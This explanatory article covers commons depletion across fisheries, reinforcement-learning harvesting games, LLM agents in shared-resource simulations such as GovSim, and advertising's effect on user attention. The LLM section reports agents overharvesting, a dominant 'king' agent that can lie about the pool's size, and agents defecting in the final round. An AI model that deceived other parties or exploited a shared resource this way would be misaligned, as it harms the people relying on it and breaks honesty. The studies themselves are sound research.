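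Under this growth curve, a tiny stock multiplies extremely fast, so the fish never die out. They can die out if the stock instead grows by a constant percentage. With γ = 0.95, a sole owner then leaves 95 percent of the fish each season, and two rivals together leave about 90.5 percent. If the fish increase by 8 percent a season, the owner's stock grows by 2.6 percent after each season's harvest, while the rivals' stock shrinks by 2.3 percent a season toward zero. The owner's stock grows and the rivals' stock shrinks whenever the fish increase by between about 5.3 and 10.5 percent a season.

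### When rivals hold back

Rivalry doesn't always cause overuse, even in theory. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied games like Levhari and Mirman's in which agents respond only to the current stock. They found an example where rivals take too little. A rule that depends on the stock can work like a threat. If each agent will fish heavily once the stock drops below some level, neither wants to push it that low. But the rivals' combined rewards always fell short of the best they could have achieved together, even when they left plenty of fish.

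Agents that remember what the others did can make threats directly. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) applied this idea to the fish war. Suppose each agent takes half of the sole owner's catch as long as the other does the same, and both return to the rivals' harvest forever if either takes more. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, an agent that cheats gains about 0.11 units of reward, after allowing for the smaller stock it leaves behind, then loses about 2.1 because cooperation ends. The threat can sustain full cooperation at any γ above about 0.55.

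Threats work only if the agents notice cheating, and the northern cod shows how hard it can be even to count fish. Cave also found that repeated or severe cheating limits how much cooperation is possible. According to Hannesson's *Fishing as a Supergame* (1997), when fish move around a lot, threats can keep only a fairly small group cooperating at reasonable discount rates.

In theory, many outcomes are possible. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that if the resource is productive enough, a standard version of the problem has infinitely many equilibria (situations in which no agent gains by changing its plan alone). In some, the stock stays close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before agents overuse it. With enough agents, harvesting as fast as possible is also an equilibrium. Using a more recent model, *The Tragedy of the Commons in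 Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) finds that the resource declines as more populations draw on it but doesn't always run out.

### Leaving for the next stock

An agent that can move elsewhere has even less reason to hold back. Suppose there are ten full ponds, each holding 1,000 fish and able to supply 125 a year. An agent that empties one pond a year takes 1,000 fish a year for ten years. Someone who owned all ten could take 1,250 a year indefinitely. But the agent doesn't own them, so whoever comes next can take any fish it leaves.

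The economist Mancur Olson called takers with no lasting tie to a place "roving bandits". The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* describes how marine scientists applied the term to distant fleets and buyers, with sea urchins as a leading example. According to Johnson, Wilson and colleagues in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*, Japan's own urchin stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, and buyers supplying the Japanese market turned to increasingly distant coasts. They reached Maine in 1987, when harvesters landed 1.4 million pounds. Landings peaked at about 42 million pounds in 1993 and had fallen to 1.45 million by 2009. Revenue kept rising for two years after landings peaked because the price was rising.

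Within Maine, the harvest began near Portland in the west and moved east, county by county. Divers described the same pattern from ledge to ledge, only faster, though Johnson and colleagues had no landings data at that scale. In 1994 the state stopped issuing new licenses, which limited how many people could harvest urchins but not who could use a particular ledge, so a diver who left urchins on a ledge to grow had no claim to them later. Urchins also don't always come back after heavy harvesting, because kelp grows where they used to graze and shelters large crabs that eat young urchins.

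The sea cucumber trade shows how moving on to new sources can hide the damage from buyers. *Contagious exploitation of marine resources* (Eriksson, Osterblom and colleagues, 2015) analyzed imports into Hong Kong, most of them for consumers in mainland China. Between 1996 and 2011, the number of supplying countries rose from 35 to 83. Exports from the ten largest suppliers of 1996 fell from 4,481 to 2,445 tonnes, and their share of the trade dropped from 92 to 43 percent. New suppliers made up the difference, so the total stayed fairly stable. Neither distance from Hong Kong nor the quality of a country's government explained which countries joined.

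Falling exports are weaker evidence of decline than a count of the animals, and farmed sea cucumbers probably supplied some of the later trade. But anyone who watched only total exports would have missed the decline in the older fisheries, just as a skipper watching catch rates can miss a shrinking stock.

### Twelve learners picking apples

The agents in these theories work out their best plans in advance. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) instead let twelve agents learn by trial and error. The agents move on a two-dimensional grid and earn reward only by picking apples. Each sees only the part of the grid near it, learns separately from the others, and has a discount factor of 0.99.

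Apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, the chance that one reappears on an empty spot depends on how many apples lie within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Once the agents have picked an area bare, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. An agent can also tag another agent with a beam, removing it from the game for 25 steps. Tagging doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but the target can't pick apples while it is out, and the attacker loses a little time aiming.

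One agent's reward reveals little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all the agents per step.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking gives about 500, while picking that stops halfway through the episode gives about 250.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 1 when everyone earns the same.
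- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out after being tagged.

At first the agents wandered at random and picked whatever apples they came across. The trees stayed full, and efficiency was close to its peak. Over the first 900 or so episodes, the agents learned to head for dense patches and to stop using the beam, which seemed to gain them nothing.

The agents then became so good at picking apples that, from about episode 900, they stripped the map faster than the apples could regrow. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random. The apples were gone by about step 500 of an episode, and no more could grow.

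Recovery began around episode 1,500. The agents learned that when apples were scarce, tagging a rival left more for themselves, and they gradually began tagging when apples were plentiful too. Peace declined while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their starting levels. More agents were out of the game at any moment, so fewer were picking, and the recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, even late in training.

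This experiment separates rivalry from other causes of depletion better than most. The agents went through hundreds of steps of shortage in each episode, so the reset didn't hide the damage. A lone learner found a nearly optimal, sustainable way to pick, so impatience alone is also an unlikely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the lone learner had a smaller map.

Another test gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, in effect becoming its sole owner, and generally maintained a healthy stock of apples there. It covered less ground than the others and earned more, while they depleted most of the rest of the map. When all twelve had the beam and the map had walled areas, inequality rose as exclusion became easier. On a map where one area was more productive than the rest, the first agent to learn to keep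 others out held its advantage until the experiment ended.

Agents can also fight too much. After 3,000 episodes, an agent always earned more by adopting a policy that used the beam, no matter how many others did. But average reward was highest when seven of the twelve agents didn't use it. So the agents had an incentive to fight more than was good for the group, just as they'd had an incentive to pick too much earlier.

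### A different map reverses the result

Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents, includes the apple game under the name Commons Harvest. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tested three learning algorithms on two versions of the game. Any agent can reach the apples on the open map, while the closed map puts them in rooms that an agent can defend. Each algorithm had a selfish version, trained on the agent's own reward, and a prosocial version, trained on the group's.

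| Average reward per agent | Open map | Closed map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish learners | about 16 | 51 to 99 |
| Prosocial learners | 51 to 66 | 17 to 28 |
| Random play | 30 | 0.3 |

On the open map, the selfish learners got about half the reward of agents moving at random, even after long training. All three algorithms did almost equally badly, which strongly supports Perolat and colleagues' tragedy phase. On the closed map, the selfish learners did better than the prosocial ones, probably because an agent that can guard a room has a private reason to look after the apples in it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes a harder version in which guarding a room takes two agents, each of which has to trust the other not to overpick.

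Prosocial training was also fragile. When Leibo and colleagues mixed in unfamiliar agents on the open map, the prosocial learners left apples for them as they had learned to do for each other, and their rewards dropped to between 5.5 and 24.5. The selfish learners' rewards stayed at about 16.

In a small grid world, researchers can isolate a cause by removing the beam, or giving it to only one agent, and running the same game again, which nobody can do with a cod fishery. These games show that skilled, self-interested learners can destroy a stock that a lone learner would keep, but not how often this happens elsewhere, because their designers chose the regrowth rule and the position of the walls. Moving the walls was enough to reverse the ranking of the learners. The agents also can't talk or make agreements, and in Perolat and colleagues' game all rivals look alike, so an agent can't single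 out one that harmed it earlier. People in the communities that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied could talk, make agreements and recognize one another, and many of those communities sustained their shared resources.

### Taking turns

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) found a much more peaceful way to reduce the number of agents harvesting at once. They simulated a fishery with up to 64 agents. Each chose how much effort to put into fishing, and the catch per unit of effort rose with the stock. Each agent could see only its own latest effort and reward, not the stock or the other agents. An episode ended after 500 steps, or earlier if the fish ran out.

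The researchers then showed every agent a number that cycled through a fixed sequence and was unrelated to the fish. In one run with four agents, two learned to fish when the number was 1 or 3 and the other two when it was 2 or 4. In the same setting without the signal, all the agents in a sustainable group fished at every step, at about 40 percent effort. With two agents and three numbers, the agents took turns on the first two and both rested on the third.

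The signal widened the range of fish stocks that the agents could sustain by 46 percent on average. Total reward rose by 258 percent on average, partly because groups without the signal sometimes ran out of fish early and earned very little. The length of the signal's cycle didn't have to match the number of agents, and longer cycles tended to help more. With 32 agents and moderately scarce fish, a cycle of 16 numbers raised total reward by 263 percent and a cycle of 48 raised it by 474 percent.

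This setup doesn't punish agents for fishing out of turn. The signal seems to help mainly with coordination, since agents that act independently and have no shared signal can't reliably avoid all fishing hard at once. In the scarcest settings, agents exhausted the fish with or without the signal. When Danassis and colleagues used DDPG, another standard learning algorithm, the agents didn't find a sustainable policy in any setting.

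Another approach changes how agents learn from each other's gains. In Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues' *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), training depends on each action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's average behavior in that situation. Each agent learns from an adjusted version, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also uses for simulated investors. With one other agent, it is:

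adjusted advantage = own advantage + βγ × (own past advantages, discounted) × (other agent's advantage)

Here β sets how much weight the other agent gets. The last term favors actions that also benefit the other agent if an agent has done better than expected so far, and actions that hurt the other if it has done worse. This builds something like Cave's conditional cooperation into the learning rule.

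Duque and colleagues tested the method with seven agents on Melting Pot's open apple map. Their best agent from ten training runs scored 1.63, above every method they compared it with. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of entries to a Melting Pot contest, explains that a score of 0 matches the worst of the standard comparison agents and 1 matches the best. A typical run may have scored well below the best of the ten. The method requires each agent to estimate what is good for the others, which could be difficult if those agents have reasons to hide it.

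In both methods, all the agents draw on one environment. But many real resources consist of smaller pools, each shared by a different set of neighbors. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether an adaptive rule for dividing the harvest can sustain cooperation in such pools.

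## Language-model agents sharing a resource

The agents in the apple game learned about regrowth only after they had stripped the trees many times. Agents built on language models can read in their instructions how fast the resource regrows, and they can often discuss the harvest with each other. Even so, they sometimes deplete the resource they share.

### A lake that doubles every month

The best-known test is GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model play fishermen who share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and talk about it. The fish left in the lake then double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the lake collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months. The agents graze sheep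 on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river in two other versions with the same arithmetic.

If each of the five agents catches 10 tonnes, 50 of the lake's 100 tonnes remain and double to 100, so the agents can keep catching this much every month. If each catches 12, the lake holds 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third. The agents then try to catch 60 tonnes and empty the lake.

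As in the pond, an agent has less reason to hold back when others share the lake. A tonne left there becomes two within a month, but if the agent expects all five agents to clear the lake at that point, its share of those two tonnes would be only 0.4 tonnes.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs of each version. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 percent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent. Most of the others never did, and many emptied the resource in the first month.

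When the researchers removed discussion among agents for the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22 percent. Another test drew on a question from moral philosophy, "What if everybody does that?", by adding a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Models that hadn't already been lasting the full 12 months survived about 4 months longer on average. The stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the agents also no longer had to calculate that limit themselves.

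### Later models on the same lake

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery version with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for 12 months in every run. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but with the hint it took exactly the sustainable catch every month. These success rates are higher than in the original study partly because the fishery is the easiest of the three versions.

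Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that combined two models. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 persuaded a single GPT-4o-mini to cut its catch after the first month, and the fish population survived. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini in the group, it survived in one run out of three. With three, the fish were gone before the agents' first discussion.

More recent models still fail fairly often. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a fishery where agents could talk to each other and each needed 7 tonnes a month to stay in the game. With a healthy lake, 72.5 percent of runs reached the twelfth month with at least one agent still fishing, and 52.5 percent did so without any agent starving.

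### An energy reserve under scarcity

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) replaced the lake with a shared energy reserve and varied how fast it regrew. Four copies of one model each run a household that generates surplus electricity by day and needs more at night. Each copy can store energy in its household's battery, contribute to the reserve, draw from it, or switch off some appliances. It is instructed to keep its own household's electricity running for as long as the simulation lasts. It is told that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity, but not told to protect the reserve. The copies can't communicate or see each other's past choices.

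The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and follows the same logistic growth as the pond, so it regrows fastest at 30 kWh, its starting level. Together the households need 11 kWh from it each round. The researchers set the peak regrowth above, at or below 11 kWh a round and ran each setting ten times for 24 rounds. Their main measure, the reserve gap, is the average shortfall below the level of fastest regrowth, as a fraction of that level.

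| Peak regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Calculated self-interest, γ = 0.95 | Calculated self-interest, γ = 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.582 |

All three models sustained the reserve when regrowth could cover demand but overdrew it when regrowth fell short. At the lowest regrowth rate, they emptied it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. The households then had to buy power from the grid, and more than 93 percent of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

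The last two columns show what households would do if each calculated its own best plan, given what the others were doing. At γ = 0.95 they would sustain the reserve even under scarcity, without any concern for each other. At γ = 0.90 they would drain it about as badly as Grok-4.3 did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore describe the groups as behaving like impatient optimizers, but they don't claim that the models have a particular discount rate. The calculation is approximate and covers only plans that use constant fractions, such as always requesting 80 percent of what the household still needs.

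A much simpler rule, in which every household just covers its own shortfall each round, would produce a similar pattern. The reserve would hold whenever regrowth matched demand and run down otherwise. At the lowest regrowth rate, ignoring wear and private batteries, the reserve would be empty in about ten rounds. The models took between 14 and 20 rounds on average to empty it, so they may have held back a little, though energy in their batteries could also explain the delay.

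### Laws the agents write themselves

People often protect shared resources by making rules. Rehm let agents do the same on the GovSim lake. After each harvest, agents could propose laws, written as short programs, to do things such as limit catches, fine an agent, share out savings or expel a member. Software checked each proposal and previewed its effects, and the law took effect if a majority voted for it.

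With a healthy lake, the community lasted 12 months without anyone starving in 75.0 percent of runs, up from 52.5 percent. This is tentative evidence of an improvement, since the difference was significant before Rehm corrected for running six such tests (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.211).

Under severe scarcity, self-government barely helped, raising survival without starvation from 0 to 2.5 percent. In this version the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 tonnes a month, while five agents need 35. They can't all survive on the harvest alone, so the group needs either earlier savings or fewer members. Agents the group expels don't count as having starved.

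Across all the self-governing runs, 16.9 percent of the laws agents proposed had a preview that named someone to be expelled. Only 1.6 percent of these passed, compared with 35.4 percent of proposed catch limits. Giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start raised survival without starvation under severe scarcity to 27.5 percent, mostly because agents voted to share out the units. These failures therefore occur partly because agents are reluctant to expel anyone, which is a different problem from not knowing how much to fish.

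### Larger groups and unequal power

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write collective and selfish harvesting strategies and turn them into code. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude (collective or selfish) of more successful peers. On a scale from the worst possible total reward to the best, the population reached 91 percent when the strategies played a common-pool game in groups of 4, and 15 percent in groups of 64.

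Selection between groups probably explains the difference. Some groups of four contain only collective strategies, and these groups can do so well that other users copy their strategies. A group of 64 will almost always include selfish strategies that profit from the others' restraint. But Willis and colleagues wrote the selfishness into the prompts, so their result shows how a selfish instruction can spread and doesn't measure how selfish the models are without one.

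Unequal power can also undo cooperation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of $120 that doubled after each harvest, as in GovSim. All four were equals in one version, but in the others one agent moved last, after seeing what the rest had taken. This agent was either a "boss", with the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything left. In the harshest version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

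| Share of runs lasting 12 rounds | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each entry is based on only five runs. Across all eleven models Borah tested, survival fell by 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king and 87.3 percent with a king who could lie.

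The high scores among equals don't mean that these models would do as well in GovSim. Taking $3 earns an agent one point, but leaving it in the pool immediately earns every agent 0.75 points, so an agent that holds back gives up only 0.25 points. That may be why GPT-4o-mini could sustain this pool among equals even though it emptied Curvo and colleagues' lake in a month.

### Why do the agents take too much?

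Older and smaller models probably overharvest mainly because they calculate poorly. In the first month of Curvo and colleagues' simulation, every copy of GPT-4o-mini took exactly 20 tonnes, an equal fifth of the lake's stock. The agents seem to have divided up the stock instead of its regrowth. Piatti and colleagues gave their models separate quizzes on the skills involved. Scores on choosing a sustainable harvest accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long different models survived, though more capable models may just be better at both tasks. Even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30 percent of the time.

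Distrust could also lead each agent to take 20 tonnes. An agent that expects the other four to take 20 each has little reason to leave the last 20 in the lake. But the hint that improved GPT-4o-mini's results gave no assurance that the others would hold back. If distrust had been the main problem, the hint shouldn't have helped so much, unless the agents also took it as a shared rule that everyone would follow.

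In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) manipulated the agents' attitudes more directly by telling them how much they liked, trusted or deferred to each other. In groups of three, positive relations gave clearly better results than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, so induced distrust does harm. But compared with giving agents no information about their relations, describing positive ones helped some models and made others worse in some settings, which suggests that distrust isn't the usual reason for failure.

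Prompting agents to predict what the others will do has mixed effects as well. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without discussion on Qwen3.5-35B. With an ordinary prompt, the resource lasted an average of 26.5 percent of the 12 rounds. With three prediction-based methods, it lasted 16.4, 32.2 and 46.5 percent. Yuan and colleagues think an agent that predicts heavy harvesting by others may take this as a reason to harvest first. The resource lasted 85.2 percent of the rounds with their own method, which instead had each agent work out from the situation how the group should divide the work or the resource.

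Short-sightedness is harder to test, because nobody sets a discount factor for a language model. It would have to be extreme to explain depletion in GovSim, where the remaining fish double every month and a lone agent would preserve the stock at any discount factor γ above 0.5. The energy study makes milder impatience look plausible, but it acknowledges that poor planning, a misunderstanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. The study also never gave one model the whole reserve to manage, which would have shown whether depletion required rivals. In BioBlue, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much even when it harvested alone.

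The wording of the task matters more than any of these explanations would predict. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but described it as a shared house where trash piles up and the agents must remove it. Eight of eleven models kept the house livable in every run, while only three of the same eleven had sustained the lake. In some discussions, agents proposed taking turns, as housemates do with chores, but they never proposed this in the fishery.

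Rehm found similar swings in voting. Agents approved the same law 8.3 percent of the time when the preview named the member it would expel, but 54.7 percent when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Under severe scarcity, 91 percent voted for their own removal after reading a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after reading one about self-interest. These results are hard to reconcile with a model that has a fixed level of greed or patience.

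### Does stronger reasoning help?

More reasoning sometimes helps. In Rehm's severe scarcity condition, letting the agents reason at length raised survival without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. All eleven successful runs involved removing members from the group, so the agents had become more willing to shrink the group but not necessarily better at managing the fish. In the energy study, high reasoning effort reduced Gemini's reserve gap from 0.455 to 0.102 at the lowest regrowth rate.

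The same change had no detectable effect on the other two models in that study. GPT-5.4-mini's gap went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok-4.3's from 0.576 to 0.581, and both differences could be due to chance. Among Borah's equal agents, o4-mini was the only one of the six models in the table to lose the pool. It is trained to reason before it answers, but so is o3, which never lost the pool. Borah also describes an earlier experiment on contributions to a shared fund, in which reasoning models free-rode more than other models.

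Models that answer quiz questions correctly don't always sustain the pool either. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 of Borah's quiz questions about the king's game, then lost the pool in the first round of every run of that game. o4-mini caught every lie about the pool's size in a quiz, but its groups lasted only 1.2 rounds on average when the king could lie. The dominant agent's harvest predicted survival much better than quiz scores did.

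Better reasoning can help an agent find a sustainable harvest, but it can also help it recognize when restraint no longer benefits it. Borah's agents knew how many rounds remained. In the runs that lasted to the end, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, much as the best policy for a ten-year training episode is to empty the pond in year ten. Whether more reasoning protects a resource therefore depends on what the agent gains by protecting it. These studies tested only fairly small or older models, not the strongest ones available by late 2026.

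### How much comes from knowing the story

In Yuan and colleagues' tests with the ordinary prompt, the resource lasted 46.5 percent of the 12 rounds as a fishery, 21.3 percent as a pasture and 11.7 percent as a polluted river. Piatti and colleagues had also seen the best results in the fishery. The arithmetic is identical in all three scenarios, so the difference must come from the story. Language models are trained on a lot of text about overfishing, so they may treat the lake as a parable about restraint and limit their catch.

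Piatti and colleagues suggest that the models did better in the fishery because it involves only fish and is therefore simpler to think about, while the other versions require agents to relate sheep to grass or production to pollution. Familiarity is another possible reason, but the most famous version of the parable, Hardin's, is about a pasture, and the models did much worse there.

GovSim's code and prompts have been public since 2024, so later models could have seen the game in training, along with its answer of 10 tonnes each. None of these studies checks for this directly. One test would be to keep the story and change the growth rule. If the remaining fish grew by half each month instead of doubling, five agents could sustainably take only about 6.7 tonnes each from a full lake. Agents that repeated the memorized answer of 10 would empty it in the third month.

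## User attention as a renewable stock

In the apple game and GovSim, researchers wrote the rule for how the resource regrows. No one writes the rule for how website users' attention recovers, but companies have learned something about it through large experiments. Most of these experiments concern advertising, because a company can easily change the number of ads and measure what it earns.

The stock is people's willingness to look at what a service shows them, click on it and come back. The harvest is the ads they see or click. Ads deplete the stock indirectly, by changing what people expect. After enough useless ads, people stop looking, and after enough interruptions, they open the app less often. The stock regrows when people have better experiences or forget the bad ones, and when new users arrive.

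Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, split a feed's advertising revenue into factors, roughly as follows:

revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × price per click

Showing five ads per session instead of four raises revenue by 25 percent on the first day. If people gradually come to click on 20 percent fewer of the ads they see, that gain disappears, and if they also visit less often, the company earns less than it did with four.

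Companies usually evaluate an increase in ads with an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups for a few days or weeks. Users who see more ads still have the habits they formed under the old version. A short test therefore measures how much the company can take from the existing stock of attention, and ends before the stock has had time to respond.

### How Google measured ads blindness

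Google's search-ads team found a way to measure the slower response, described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). The team studied "ads blindness", people's learned tendency to ignore ads, and its opposite, "ads sightedness". Running an ordinary test for longer wasn't enough, because the immediate difference between two versions is often much larger than the learned one and shifts with the season and with other changes to the site.

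Their solution was to add a post-period. After one group has seen more ads than the other for several months, both groups get the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often users click must come from what they learned earlier. But the result arrives only after the treatment has ended.

To follow the change as it happened, the team added a "cookie-day" experiment, named after cookies, the small files that identify a browser. Each day, it randomly picks a new set of browsers from a large pool that almost always gets the old version, and gives them the new version for that day only. That day, these browsers and the long-term group see the same kind of page and differ only in their history. If the one-day group clicks on 3.0 percent of ads and the long-term group on 2.7 percent, for example, months of extra ads have reduced willingness to click by a tenth.

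The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, much as a pond's stock does when an agent takes a fixed share of it.

The new level depended on how good the ads were. The team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the page each ad led to. A blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), explains that showing more ads lowers their average quality because the site has to reach deeper into its inventory.

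In response to these results, Google changed the auction that ranks its search ads in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures. They had few long-term studies to learn from because each took about three months, and they found the effects of page design changes much harder to predict.

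LinkedIn used a similar method and found milder effects. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed from 3 to 9 (the usual gap was 6) while keeping ad quality constant. For each gap, about a million members saw it all the time and a much larger group saw it only occasionally. Over three months, members learned to click less when ads were closely spaced and more when they were widely spaced. These learned changes were much smaller than the immediate ones, but most were still growing when the researchers reported them.

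The effect was largest among members who rarely used LinkedIn. Over the long term, the number of people interacting with the feed changed measurably, but the total number of interactions did not. Frequent users produce most of the interactions, so a company that tracked only the total could miss the loss of occasional users.

### Twenty-one months of audio ads

The clearest numbers come from an experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service that interrupts its music with ads. The experiment ran from June 2014 to April 2016 with almost 35 million listeners, and Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed it in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. Nine groups heard different amounts of advertising in the mobile app, and a control group heard the usual amount.

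| Group | Ads per hour | Listening time in the final month | Approximate total ads heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest ads | 2.7 | 101.8 | 77 |
| Usual number | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Most ads | 5.0 | 97.1 | 134 |

The last two columns are relative to the control group, and the final one comes from multiplying ads per hour by listening time.

On average, one more ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1 percent. A 10 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2 percent at first and about 0.7 percent by the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a one-month test would have captured less than a third of it. In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) also found that listening took more than a year to stabilize.

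People mostly responded by using Pandora less often. Of the decline in listening, 42 percent came from listeners using it on fewer days, 40 percent from people not using it at all in the final month, and only about 18 percent from shorter listening on the days people used it. Time per active day is therefore a hyperstable measure, like the cod fleet's catch per hour, because it barely changes as people use the service less often or stop. The people most bothered by ads may also leave first, which makes the remaining listeners look more tolerant.

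Pandora's extra ads reduced the stock, but didn't deplete it in the sense of making later harvests smaller. Even in the final month, the group with the most ads heard about a third more of them in total than the control group. Listening fell in a nearly straight line as ads increased. If that line continued, the total number of ads heard would peak at about 26 per hour, when people would listen half as much as they would without ads. Nobody tested more than about five per hour, and listeners might well leave much faster before 26. Still, the usual number of ads per hour was probably far below the number that would maximize the total heard. Some listeners who disliked the ads bought an ad-free subscription, so Pandora didn't lose all the revenue from them.

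Pandora would have erred in the other direction if it had relied on its ordinary records. Goli and colleagues analyzed only the control group, using several standard statistical methods, and estimated that each extra hourly ad reduced listening by 3.5 to 11.5 percent, depending on the method. One likely reason for the error is that advertisers limit how often one person can hear the same ad. Heavy listeners use up the ads available to them, so more listening lowers the ad load, while a lower ad load also increases listening.

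### Facebook users who see no ads

Two experiments on Facebook suggest that attention can be hard to exhaust. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 US users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid most ads for 413 of them, cutting ads from about 13 percent of the content they saw to about 2 percent.

These users saw 82 percent fewer ads than a control group but spent only 6 percent more time on the site, or about 40 seconds more a day. The increase wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was in two others that gave less weight to extreme values. It stayed about the same over 19 weeks.

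The nine-year experiment is much larger. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts, 0.5 percent of all users by 2022, to a group that sees almost no ads. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, offered 53,166 people, some with ads and some without, a random amount of money to give up Facebook for a month. Some of the offers were real, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median person wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study would probably have detected a difference of more than about $3.

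Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. The survey also reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed anyone the ads had already driven away.

### Are these results in conflict?

The experiments' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues calculate that a 10 percent increase in Facebook ads reduces time on the site by about 0.7 percent, the same as Pandora's long-run figure. Their equivalent figure for the nine-year experiment is 0.94 percent. The Pandora and Facebook responses are both small, although Pandora's looks alarming compared with the result of a one-month test and Facebook's looks reassuring given how many ads were removed.

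The lack of a growing effect over 19 weeks is weaker evidence than it seems. Pandora's effect took over a year to develop, and measuring it precisely required millions of listeners. The Facebook users could still see ads on their phones. They had also all joined the study through a Facebook ad, so they may have been unusually tolerant of advertising.

Google's much stronger reaction makes sense if people stop clicking on ads more readily than they stop visiting a site. A search engine paid per click can then lose revenue even if everyone keeps searching. Good ads can also increase the stock of attention. Goli and colleagues describe a search-engine experiment in which people used the site more when ads were more prominent, probably because some ads helped them find what they wanted.

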